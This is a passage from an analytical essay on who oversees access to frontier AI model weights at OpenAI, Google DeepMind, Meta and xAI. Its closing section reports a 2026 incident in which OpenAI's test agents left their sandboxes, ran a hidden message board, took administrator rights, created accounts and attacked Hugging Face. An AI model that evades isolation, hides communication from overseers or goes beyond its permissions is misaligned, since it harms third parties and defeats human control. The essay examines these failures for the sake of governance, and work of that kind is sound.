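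This is an unusually strong rule for a company preparing to go public, but it applies only to directors. It doesn't cover an executive who loosens access to save money unless the question reaches the board or the committee. Directors can also disagree about what the mission requires. A director could vote in good faith for faster, looser access because they believe humanity is better off if OpenAI gets to powerful AI before its competitors do.

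Clause 13 might give the committee a way to check what it hears. The PBC must provide the nonprofit, free of charge, with the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to research, AI models and employees. If the two sides can't agree on what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. For example, the board could ask for two security engineers to spend a month comparing the approver list with the written policy.

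The engineers would normally still work for the managers whose settings they were checking, so the nonprofit would do better to hire its own. The clause also doesn't mention the SSC. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, claims that the agreement requires the nonprofit to properly staff and resource the committee. This goes further than the text, which gives the nonprofit a right to ask for resources but no stated duty to spend them on oversight.

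Under the agreement, members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Attorney General Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC four times a year. SSC members have no such duty, so the state may hear about security more often from the company's managers than from the directors who oversee them. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority.

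### Two formal delays

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also testified that the committee's questions or requests for data before a final review had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback.

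This is good evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. It sees models before release, asks for more information and sometimes delays the release. The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee hasn't yet asked for anything management badly wanted to refuse. It is hard to tell which without knowing what the two models were, how long the delays lasted and why the committee asked for them.

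All of this concerns releases. The testimony from Kolter that critics have quoted doesn't cover access rules, though he might have discussed them if a lawyer had asked. According to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, a report on the committee's newest member, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. A final say on who inside the company can copy a model would go considerably further.

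OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is less informative. The company wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that "we paused training and evaluation of our most capable models" to work on safety and security, which put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. The pause took models out of use inside the company, which is closer to a decision on access than a delayed release is. It is unclear whether "we" includes the SSC.

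### Who does the committee's work?

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and most of the hires it has announced are for grantmaking. As of September, the nonprofit had no chief executive.

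Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the same trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He answered that the PBC does the research "and ensures safety", and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The critics take this as a sign that OpenAI has forgotten that the nonprofit is also supposed to oversee the company. That may be unfair, since the question was about research, and a board can oversee a company without doing its own research. But his answer does leave safety to the company that the nonprofit is meant to oversee.

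The committee may have help that outsiders can't see. When OpenAI created the committee, the company said it would retain outside experts, including the former cybersecurity official Rob Joyce, and PBC employees could be working for the committee under clause 13. A committee like this can review a new model with little staff, because the company brings it finished test results and asks for a decision. But nobody brings it the approver list, so someone has to check the list every few weeks, and part-time directors are unlikely to do that themselves.

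Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's audit, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. A year later, that condition doesn't seem to have been met.

### Nine people on both boards

The nonprofit's power over the PBC also depends on who sits on the nonprofit's board. Nine of its 11 directors are also directors of the PBC, so when the nonprofit appoints or removes a PBC director, most of the people voting are deciding about themselves or a colleague.

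Both states gave the nonprofit until late October 2026 to have at least two directors who don't serve on the PBC's board. Kolter was the only one until 9 September, when Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. The *OpenAI Report Card* says this met the minimum requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

If Kolter and Christiano wanted the nonprofit to insist on a stricter access rule that management opposed, they would need six of the board's 11 votes, so at least four PBC directors would have to side with them. In the SSC, they would need only one more vote, since it now has five members if nobody has left since November 2025.

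Some of the directors who sit on both boards also run companies that do business with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers, according to Not For Private Gain. Taylor runs Sierra, which the *OpenAI Report Card* lists as an OpenAI partner. Customers and partners benefit from getting better models sooner, and might like early access to unreleased ones. Clause 8 forbids these directors to consider such interests when they decide on safety and security, but it is hard for anyone else to tell whether they do. They must attend annual training on their separate duties to the two boards, given by the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

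One advantage of the overlap is that people who sit on both boards receive the PBC's board papers as PBC directors and can vote, while Kolter can only observe. A nonprofit board made up entirely of outsiders would be more independent but might learn less about the PBC.

Christiano, a member of the committee, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models on people's judgements of their answers. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and advises the US government on AI. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he also attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so two SSC members now attend without a vote.

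In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He says these numbers are his own beliefs rather than the output of a model. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Given these views, he is unlikely to treat security briefings as a formality, and he has the technical background to notice vague answers.

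Christiano's statement is about AI systems escaping human control. He doesn't discuss executives misusing their access, though many of the same controls would help against both. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't judge the SSC very well by that standard, because its proceedings are confidential and the documents that define its powers are unpublished.

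### Who decides whether security is good enough?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require, including security controls. The April 2025 version was still in force in September 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, that version makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining which threats matter, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

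Employees therefore judge whether the weights are secure enough, and the directors become involved afterwards. The SSC could overrule the employees by requiring a further measure under clause 11. But the framework is older than the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain points out that it doesn't mention this power or say that the committee now belongs to the nonprofit. An engineer who checked the framework to see who could stop a decision might not realise how much authority the committee has.

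The framework has a more serious gap for the most capable models. OpenAI had not specified security controls for models that reach its "critical" level, because it meant to update the framework before any model reached that level. But it had not made the update when it designated GPT-6 Astra as critical for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company announced stronger measures for Astra, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". Critics complain that it was improvising these measures. OpenAI could reply that it paused some work on Astra while it strengthened them, and in August it promised to update the framework.

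As with Anthropic's policy, the lack of specific written controls weakens the directors' position. The SSC can only ask whether the new protections seem adequate, and much of the answer has to come from the staff who designed them.

OpenAI published the separate Frontier Governance Framework, described earlier, in May 2026 to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the European code. California can penalize OpenAI under SB 53 for failing to follow it. According to Not For Private Gain, this framework omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibilities and largely applies to models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models in internal use. OpenAI could therefore change who judges its security without violating the framework that the state can enforce.

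Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's main safety policy. Even on the narrow reading, clause 9 seems to give the SSC a similar right over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the framework is a safety process for developing and deploying models. The contract that would show whether OpenAI agrees is unpublished.

### The annual report, and the lawsuit

Clause 17 requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year showing progress toward its mission. The report would be an obvious place to describe the SSC's work, but the agreement doesn't require OpenAI to mention the committee. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain when the committee used its powers, how management informed it of incidents, and how much money and staff it has, with figures comparable from year to year.

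OpenAI had published no such report by September 2026, and the first anniversary of the restructuring was on 28 October. News coverage since then doesn't appear to mention one, though OpenAI could have published it without attracting much attention. A report that arrived on time but listed only grants and new products would be more disappointing than one that arrived a few weeks late, which would be a minor breach.

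On most points, the critics don't accuse OpenAI of breaking the agreement. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as compliant on the SSC's power to halt releases, and presumes it is compliant on the approval right because nobody outside has seen the contract. The paper is more doubtful about OpenAI's compliance on resources for the nonprofit and on the rule that directors consider only the mission. Its main argument about the mission rule is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack is suggestive, but a security failure can happen even when directors care only about the mission, particularly if nobody tells them about the problem in time.

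California went further on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

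Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so the court may never have to decide what clause 9 means. The case could still reveal more about the committee, because each side in a lawsuit can usually demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, which is how the public learned about the two delays.

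## Who watches access at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI?

Mostly, the labs' own managers watch who has access. No trust or nonprofit oversees these three labs, and their published safety policies don't require any director to approve who can reach model weights. Directors of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, have a broad right to investigate. Meta names two executives who oversee the security of its weights, but xAI doesn't say who oversees the security of its own.

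California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe publicly how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained. They must also describe the internal governance that ensures they follow their own procedures. A company can apparently meet the second requirement without mentioning its directors.

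| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether weights are secure enough | The company, with no person or body named | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | The company, with no person or body named |
| Who approves changes to the safety framework | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review them | The same two executives | Not specified |
| Directors' role in published documents | Two Alphabet committees oversee risk and can investigate | Oversight of "product and regulatory compliance" | None in the framework |
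| Who controls most shareholder votes | Alphabet's two founders, neither of them its chief executive | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX, which owns xAI |

### Google DeepMind's unnamed reviewers

Google DeepMind develops Google's Gemini models. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines several Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. For each, it recommends a security level adapted from RAND's scale.

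The framework recommends "Security Level 2+" for a model that could help people carry out a devastating biological attack. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's second level, such as a dedicated insider risk team and background checks on staff with sensitive access. The framework recommends Level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, which may include controls to prevent any one person from reaching the weights on their own. It recommends Level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, but Google DeepMind stresses that the whole field would have to adopt this level.

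These levels are only recommendations. Google DeepMind can go ahead with a less protected model if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate", for example because similar models have no better protection. The framework doesn't specify who makes this assessment.

Under the framework, once a model has reached one of the thresholds, an "appropriate governance function" has to find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases it. If the threshold concerns AI research, the same approval applies to high-risk uses inside Google, such as having the model build security infrastructure. The framework has no such approval step for the security of the weights themselves.

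Google DeepMind also considers its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, enough to prevent insiders from misusing models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. That may be true of most employees, but it is less convincing for senior executives, who passed their background checks long ago and can ask for the access restrictions to be changed.

The framework's governance section is a single paragraph. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis by Frontier Risk, calls it thin. According to the section, responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but it doesn't list them. The February 2025 version of the framework was more helpful because it named internal councils that could approve the company's response when a model neared a threshold.

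Those councils still appear on the company's website. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and a vice president, Helen King. This council checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, leads a separate AGI Safety Council. A third group, the Launch Review forum, approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Any of the three might be the "appropriate governance function", but the known leaders of the two councils are managers.

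Google also has an AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. Its topics include "technical safety and security priorities", so it could discuss whether too many people can reach Gemini's weights. But its purpose is to consider the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it can only make recommendations.

### What Alphabet's directors do approve

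Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 to concentrate on regulatory and operational risks. Alphabet (2026) told its shareholders that the Audit Committee had traditionally overseen the company's risks.

It isn't obvious which Alphabet board committee would deal with a theft of model weights. The *Audit Committee Charter* covers operations and infrastructure, "particularly reliability, business continuity, and capacity", which sounds more like power failures at data centres than theft. The charter of the new Risk and Compliance Committee covers the main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and a theft could be any of these. Neither charter mentions cybersecurity, AI or model weights. The ambiguity matters less because the same three independent directors sit on both committees. Alphabet has to name the committee responsible for cyber risk in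 the cybersecurity item of its annual report, *Form 10-K*, but the disclosure rules don't require it to discuss who can approve access to Gemini.

Both committees can investigate any matter brought to their attention, with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees, and can hire their own advisers at the company's expense. The three directors could therefore hire an outside security firm to count the people who can change the access rules for Gemini's weights, and the chief executive couldn't refuse to fund the work. Their right to funding seems clearer than that of OpenAI's safety committee, since OpenAI's agreement with California gives its nonprofit only the resources it reasonably needs.

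The directors need a reason to investigate, though, and could get one in two ways without going through the chief executive. Managers responsible for risk may contact the newer committee directly at any time. The chair of the Audit Committee also meets the head of internal audit alone at least once a quarter. Internal auditors check a company's controls on the board's behalf. The charter doesn't require them to examine the approver list, but if they did and found that it had grown from four people to 40, the chair could hear about it within three months.

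Alphabet's Audit Committee has to approve changes to several company policies, including those on insider trading and foreign exchange hedging, and the Global Commitment and Signature Authority Policy. Judging by its name, this last policy determines who may sign contracts and commit money on Alphabet's behalf. Directors therefore already control a rule about who can approve things at Alphabet, and apparently find this manageable. Letting 36 more people commit the company to large contracts might well require the directors' approval, but no published rule would require it for letting 36 more people authorize access to Gemini's weights.

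The ballot for Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026 included a shareholder proposal on the board's oversight of AI, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc*. But the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes, so no such proposal can pass if both oppose it.

### The ethics board that DeepMind's founders wanted

DeepMind's founders once tried to keep Google from controlling the company's most important technology. When they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they reportedly insisted on an ethics board. *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, reported in 2019 that the two sides had signed an agreement giving this board control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

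If the report is right, the ethics board would have controlled any AGI that DeepMind built, which goes further than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has published. That control would presumably have covered who could use or copy the AGI, as well as its release. But it would have begun only once DeepMind had built an AGI, and people disagree about what counts as one. Until then, managers would have decided who had access, even to systems that were almost as capable. Google has never announced who sat on the ethics board, so outsiders couldn't tell whether its members were independent or whether they ever met.

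DeepMind's leaders also wanted more legal independence for the lab. In May 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that they had negotiated with Google for years and that the talks had failed. One idea was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because the founders thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google merged the lab with its Google Brain team in 2023, which made a separation much less likely.

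Independence would probably not have given DeepMind's board control over who could reach the weights. DeepMind trained its models on Google's computers, and the engineers who run those computers usually have administrative rights over them. A legally separate DeepMind would have needed its own access controls, or a contract limiting what Google's engineers could do, before its new board could control much. The story also suggests that private promises about governance are weak. Very few people outside Google knew what the 2014 agreement contained, so hardly anyone could object if the company stopped following it.

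### Meta puts two executives in charge

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, gives most decisions to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under him. After testing a model without its safeguards, they assign it a risk level, which determines how well Meta has to protect the weights. At the highest level, called critical, one or both of them oversee "heightened access controls to model weights".

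The same two people have a good deal of discretion, because controls at the critical level have to prevent theft and tampering only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta also acknowledges that very tight limits on access to weights are incompatible with active development, which requires a larger team to work with the model. A decision about access could therefore stop a project, and the executives who would make that decision are responsible for the company's progress in AI or report to someone who is.

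The framework's first version, from February 2025, was stricter on this point. It required Meta to stop if a model reached the critical level, while the current version allows development to continue with adequate safeguards. Under the framework, the two executives confirm any changes to it. Meta's directors may have discussed this change, but the framework didn't require them to. Anthropic's board, by comparison, has to approve changes to the RSP.

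Meta is also developing a way for staff to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. The reports will go to the internal governance function, which checks how Meta manages risk, and to the same two executives. If an engineer suspected the Chief AI Officer of giving himself improper access, the report would therefore go to that officer, among others. The framework doesn't provide for sending these reports to directors.

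Meta describes the board's role in one sentence, as oversight of "the company's product and regulatory compliance". That could include compliance with SB 53, and therefore the protection of unreleased weights, but it doesn't assign directors any particular decision. Meta's annual report, like Alphabet's, is a more natural place than the framework to explain what a board committee hears.

Meta's largest access decision is whether to publish a model's weights, which it can't undo. In August 2026 it released an open model called Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The framework treats publishing weights as a kind of deployment, which the Chief AI Officer can approve after the required risk assessment, without a board vote. Zuckerberg published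 an essay of more than 6,000 words alongside the announcement, so the decision evidently had his support.

### What happened to Grok's prompts

xAI's best-known failures of access control involved a much smaller kind of access, to the system prompt that holds the standing instructions for its chatbot, Grok. Editing the prompt changes how Grok answers, but it leaves the weights as they were. The company can undo the edit in minutes, and someone who can edit the prompt doesn't necessarily have any way to copy the model.

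In February 2025, users found the instruction about Musk and Donald Trump mentioned earlier. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led engineering, wrote on X that a recruit from OpenAI who hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture had added it without asking anyone, and that the company had since removed it. If his account is right, the more serious problem was that one person could change a public product's instructions without anyone else's approval.

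Something similar happened early on 14 May, when somebody changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X so that it would give a particular answer on a political subject. Grok then began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change broke its internal policies and that whoever made it had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. The company didn't name the person or explain how they had got round the review.

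xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts was a good idea because outsiders could look for odd instructions.

xAI's explanation didn't mention its board, and no public evidence shows that any director ordered, approved or reviewed either change. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa himself, which led to speculation, but that doesn't establish that he asked for the edit. It is also unclear who else would have heard about it as a director. When Musk set up the company in 2023, a filing in Nevada listed him as its only director, though others may have joined by 2025.

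The two episodes show that xAI had weak control over an important setting in a live product. In February, apparently nobody else had to approve a change to the prompt. By May there was a review process, but at least one person could make a change without it. A company could make the same mistake with its approver list if its written policy required a review but its software let an administrator skip it. The episodes don't show that the person who edited Grok's prompt could have stolen its weights, which may have been on separate systems with stricter controls.

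In its published framework, xAI (2026) has since listed system prompts among its safeguards, alongside safety training and filters, because they instruct the model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who can edit the prompt can weaken one of these protections without changing the weights. The framework doesn't mention any review of such edits, although xAI promised one after the May incident.

To protect the weights, xAI's framework lists encryption, real-time monitoring and role-based access. xAI also has a "Security Goal", a document that identifies the attackers it has to stop, including insiders. The document must be reviewed every year, but the framework doesn't specify who reviews it, or who would have to agree if xAI wanted to exclude some insiders from the list of attackers, as Anthropic did in 2025. The framework's governance section refers only to internal structures and to legal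 and compliance reviews. The previous version (xAI, 2025) declared that it complied with SB 53. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported a case in which xAI hadn't followed its written policy.

### When the chief executive controls the votes

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI before selling shares to the public in 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a draft of its prospectus, describes Musk as the founder, chief executive, technical chief and chairman of the board, and states that he would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the sale. An earlier draft, *S-1/A#1*, states that his shares let him elect a majority of the directors.

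The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected in a letter before the listing. CII (2026) noted that SpaceX planned to use the exemptions for controlled companies, so it wouldn't need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for nominations and pay. Musk's extra votes also had no expiry date. The audit committee must still be independent, so at least a few directors should be able to ask difficult questions about security.

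But suppose that Musk ordered a separate copy of Grok for his own use, without logging. The head of security could object, and the independent directors could too, if she told them. They might even persuade him. If they tried to overrule him, though, he could use his votes to replace directors who sided with them, and everyone involved would know this from the start. Zuckerberg is in much the same position at Meta, where he is also chairman and holds a majority of the votes. (Anthropic's founders control most shareholder votes too, but its trust elects most of the directors.)

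Alphabet is different because its controlling shareholders, Page and Brin, don't run the company. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The board, which includes Page and Brin, can overrule Pichai. If Hassabis wanted unlogged access to Gemini, several people could refuse him. The founders would be harder to refuse, and Brin has worked on Gemini in recent years, so he is a possible insider as well as an owner.

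Control by one person has some advantages. A chief executive with most of the votes can tighten access quickly, without asking a committee or worrying that investors will dismiss him for slowing down a product. He usually also owns a large part of the company, so he has good reason to prevent theft. Responsibility is clearer too, because Musk could hardly say that his board stopped him from fixing the approver list, while directors, trustees and executives at OpenAI or Anthropic could each say that someone else was supposed to check it.

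That clarity is useful mainly after something has gone wrong, because regulators and courts have an obvious person to pursue. It doesn't give anyone inside the company a way to stop him beforehand. Critics of SpaceX's structure told The Next Web (2026) that ordinary shareholders have almost no ability to replace directors or challenge management.

SpaceX's controls may also matter to other labs. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). If Anthropic runs its models on those machines, copies of Claude's weights are in data centres that a competitor operates. Encryption and contract terms may prevent SpaceX's staff from reading the weights, but Anthropic's directors would need to know about those protections as well as Anthropic's own.

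Governments can limit the power of an owner who holds most of the votes, even when other shareholders can't. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook (now Meta) $5 billion for privacy violations and ordered it to create a privacy committee of independent directors. Zuckerberg can't choose or remove the members on his own, and only the committee can dismiss the compliance officers who run the company's privacy programme. The order doesn't cover model weights, but a similar one could give a committee authority over who changes the access rules.

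## What did OpenAI's directors know, and what could they do, in 2023 and 2026?

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, because they had decided they couldn't trust what he told them. He was back within five days. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents took over parts of its research systems and attacked another company, Hugging Face. There is no public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) knew anything was wrong before the attack ended.

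### What the 2023 board hadn't heard

Four of the six members of the nonprofit's board voted to dismiss Altman on November 17, 2023. The four were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave almost no details.

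Many of the details came out in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Toner testified that the directors learned from social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Lopatto, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, recalled that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). In fairness to Altman, ChatGPT put a chat window on a model much like one OpenAI already sold, and few people at the company expected it to become so popular.

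The testimony about safety approvals is more serious. OpenAI had an internal panel, the deployment safety board, that reviewed models before release. Mira Murati testified that when she was chief technology officer, Altman told her the legal department didn't think a new model needed the panel's review, and that this was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Toner said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had also given the board of directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked.

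Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, what a nonprofit's board should do about such conduct. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he answered that a board can't accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and misleading people about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. The lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he assumed their version of events was true. But his answer makes sense, because directors who can't trust what they're told about safety reviews don't know which models have had one.

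McCauley testified that the nonprofit's structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". None of this testimony is about access to model weights. But a public launch is about the easiest event for a director to notice, so if directors learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, they had very little chance of learning about an addition to the list of people who could approve access to the weights.

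The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct didn't require them to remove him. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or security. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. OpenAI has cited this review against Toner's account, but the two can be reconciled, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he tells them about safety reviews without thinking that any particular product is dangerous.

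### Could the directors have locked Altman out?

Dismissing a chief executive ends his authority to give orders, but it doesn't by itself remove his access to the company's computers. Someone with administrative rights has to disable his accounts, and someone has to check that he can't get back in through an assistant's account or an old laptop.

On 19 November, Altman went to OpenAI's office to negotiate and posted a photograph of himself with a guest badge. He had apparently lost his ordinary access to the building. The badge doesn't show what had happened to his computer accounts or who held administrative rights that weekend.

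Whoever the administrators were, they worked for the company and probably wanted Altman back. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned and the board resigned. Murati signed too, although the board had made her interim chief executive three days earlier. To freeze access to the weights temporarily, the directors would have had to rely on managers and engineers who wanted them gone. Nothing suggests that the directors gave such an order, or that anyone misused their access that week.

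Some copies of the weights were also outside the board's control. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on its own servers and had a broad licence to use them. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that week that Microsoft had the rights, people and computing power to carry on alone if OpenAI disappeared.

### Why staff and investors prevailed

Investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied most of the company's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any employee who followed him. This made the staff's threat to quit believable. Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt.

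The board also lost the argument because it barely made its case. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, phoning employees to tell them about "an evil coup". Employees knew both men as the people who ran the company day to day. Most barely knew the board, which had given them one vague statement. Many may simply have thought the directors were wrong. Murati testified that she was worried about "the company completely blowing up".

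Altman returned, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

A better prepared board might have succeeded in removing a popular chief executive. These directors had no lasting successor ready and no explanation they were willing to publish. But dismissing someone is a clumsy way to control a particular decision. Directors who object to one release, or one change to an access rule, have to remove the person responsible, which turns everyone who depends on him against them. Hardly anyone would resign because a committee had delayed a model for a month. According to its chair, the SSC has since asked for two such delays without any pushback.

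### From a note to an attack

The second case began in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI was training and testing agents, which are AI systems that work through long tasks by themselves, in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Many of the agents were supposed to have no contact with one another. On 12 May, one of them couldn't find a file it needed, so it left a note in a shared service that supplied the agents with software, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found the note, and they gradually began using the service as a message board.

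The dates in the table come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The last column covers only public information because the SSC's proceedings are confidential.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided what to do | Public evidence that the SSC knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message | No known human decision | None |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The team, which OpenAI doesn't name | None |
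| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to a test of hacking skills | On-call staff advise that the test doesn't have to stop | None |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service, and responders find that it has been under unauthorised administrator control | Incident responders take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials | None |
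| 7 July | The hacking tests restart | OpenAI doesn't name anyone | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody, because OpenAI hasn't noticed | None |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads responders to the agents and, a day later, to the connection with Hugging Face | Responders begin stopping the tests | None with a date |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack | OpenAI doesn't name anyone | Yes: OpenAI mentions the committee's oversight of its review |

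The on-call staff's decision on 27 June, the focus of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), looks bad now but was more understandable at the time. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so strange network activity may have looked like a sign that the test was working. An engineer on call also has to decide quickly, and stopping a large test is expensive.

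But the responders had learned that day that agents were using the shared service as a message board, which the team in May had also seen. According to OpenAI, when the service crashed a week later, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know the message board existed or why it mattered. Employees had noticed the central problem at least twice, but the information hadn't reached the managers who most needed it, so it is unlikely to have reached the directors.

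By 5 July it was clear that the problem was more than an outage. On 26 June, agents had gained administrator rights over the shared service and created new accounts with the same rights. In the invented lab from earlier sections, a dishonest administrator could similarly add accounts he controls to the list of approvers. OpenAI's responders closed the route they had found, rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board, and told the service's developer about the flaw. The tests restarted on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

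Roughly 1,200 agents used that board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. The agents were trying to find out how OpenAI would score their tests. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, took internal credentials and copied private code.

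The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own systems. By 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters and could reach secrets that OpenAI kept in the cloud. According to Not For Private Gain, they read hundreds of stored credentials, the passwords and keys that programs use to log in to one another. When OpenAI's staff regained control, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

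Administrator access to a cluster can be a step towards copying the weights, but it isn't the same as having a copy. These agents also got round the access rules without asking anyone for permission, so a directors' veto over the list of approvers would not have stopped them. The directors might instead have made a difference through their decisions about how well OpenAI isolated its tests, which tests it monitored and when it could restart them.

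### When did the committee hear?

OpenAI first mentioned the SSC in its public disclosure on 21 July, when it wrote that it was conducting a review with outside advisers "and with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" (OpenAI, 2026). A spokesperson repeated this three days later, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). So the committee had presumably heard about the attack by 21 July, a day after OpenAI's staff made the connection.

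Not For Private Gain pointed out in September that the public does not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI says only, in its technical report, that the investigation and fixes went through its "established safety governance processes". It describes the SSC's general role but does not give a date or a decision.

The committee probably didn't know about the message board before the attack, since the leaders running the response in early July apparently didn't know either. It is less clear whether anyone told the committee about the crash and the administrator accounts, which those leaders did know about. A conscientious manager might have phoned Kolter, the committee's chair, on 5 July, or she might have thought that the problem was a technical fault in a test environment and that her staff had already fixed it.

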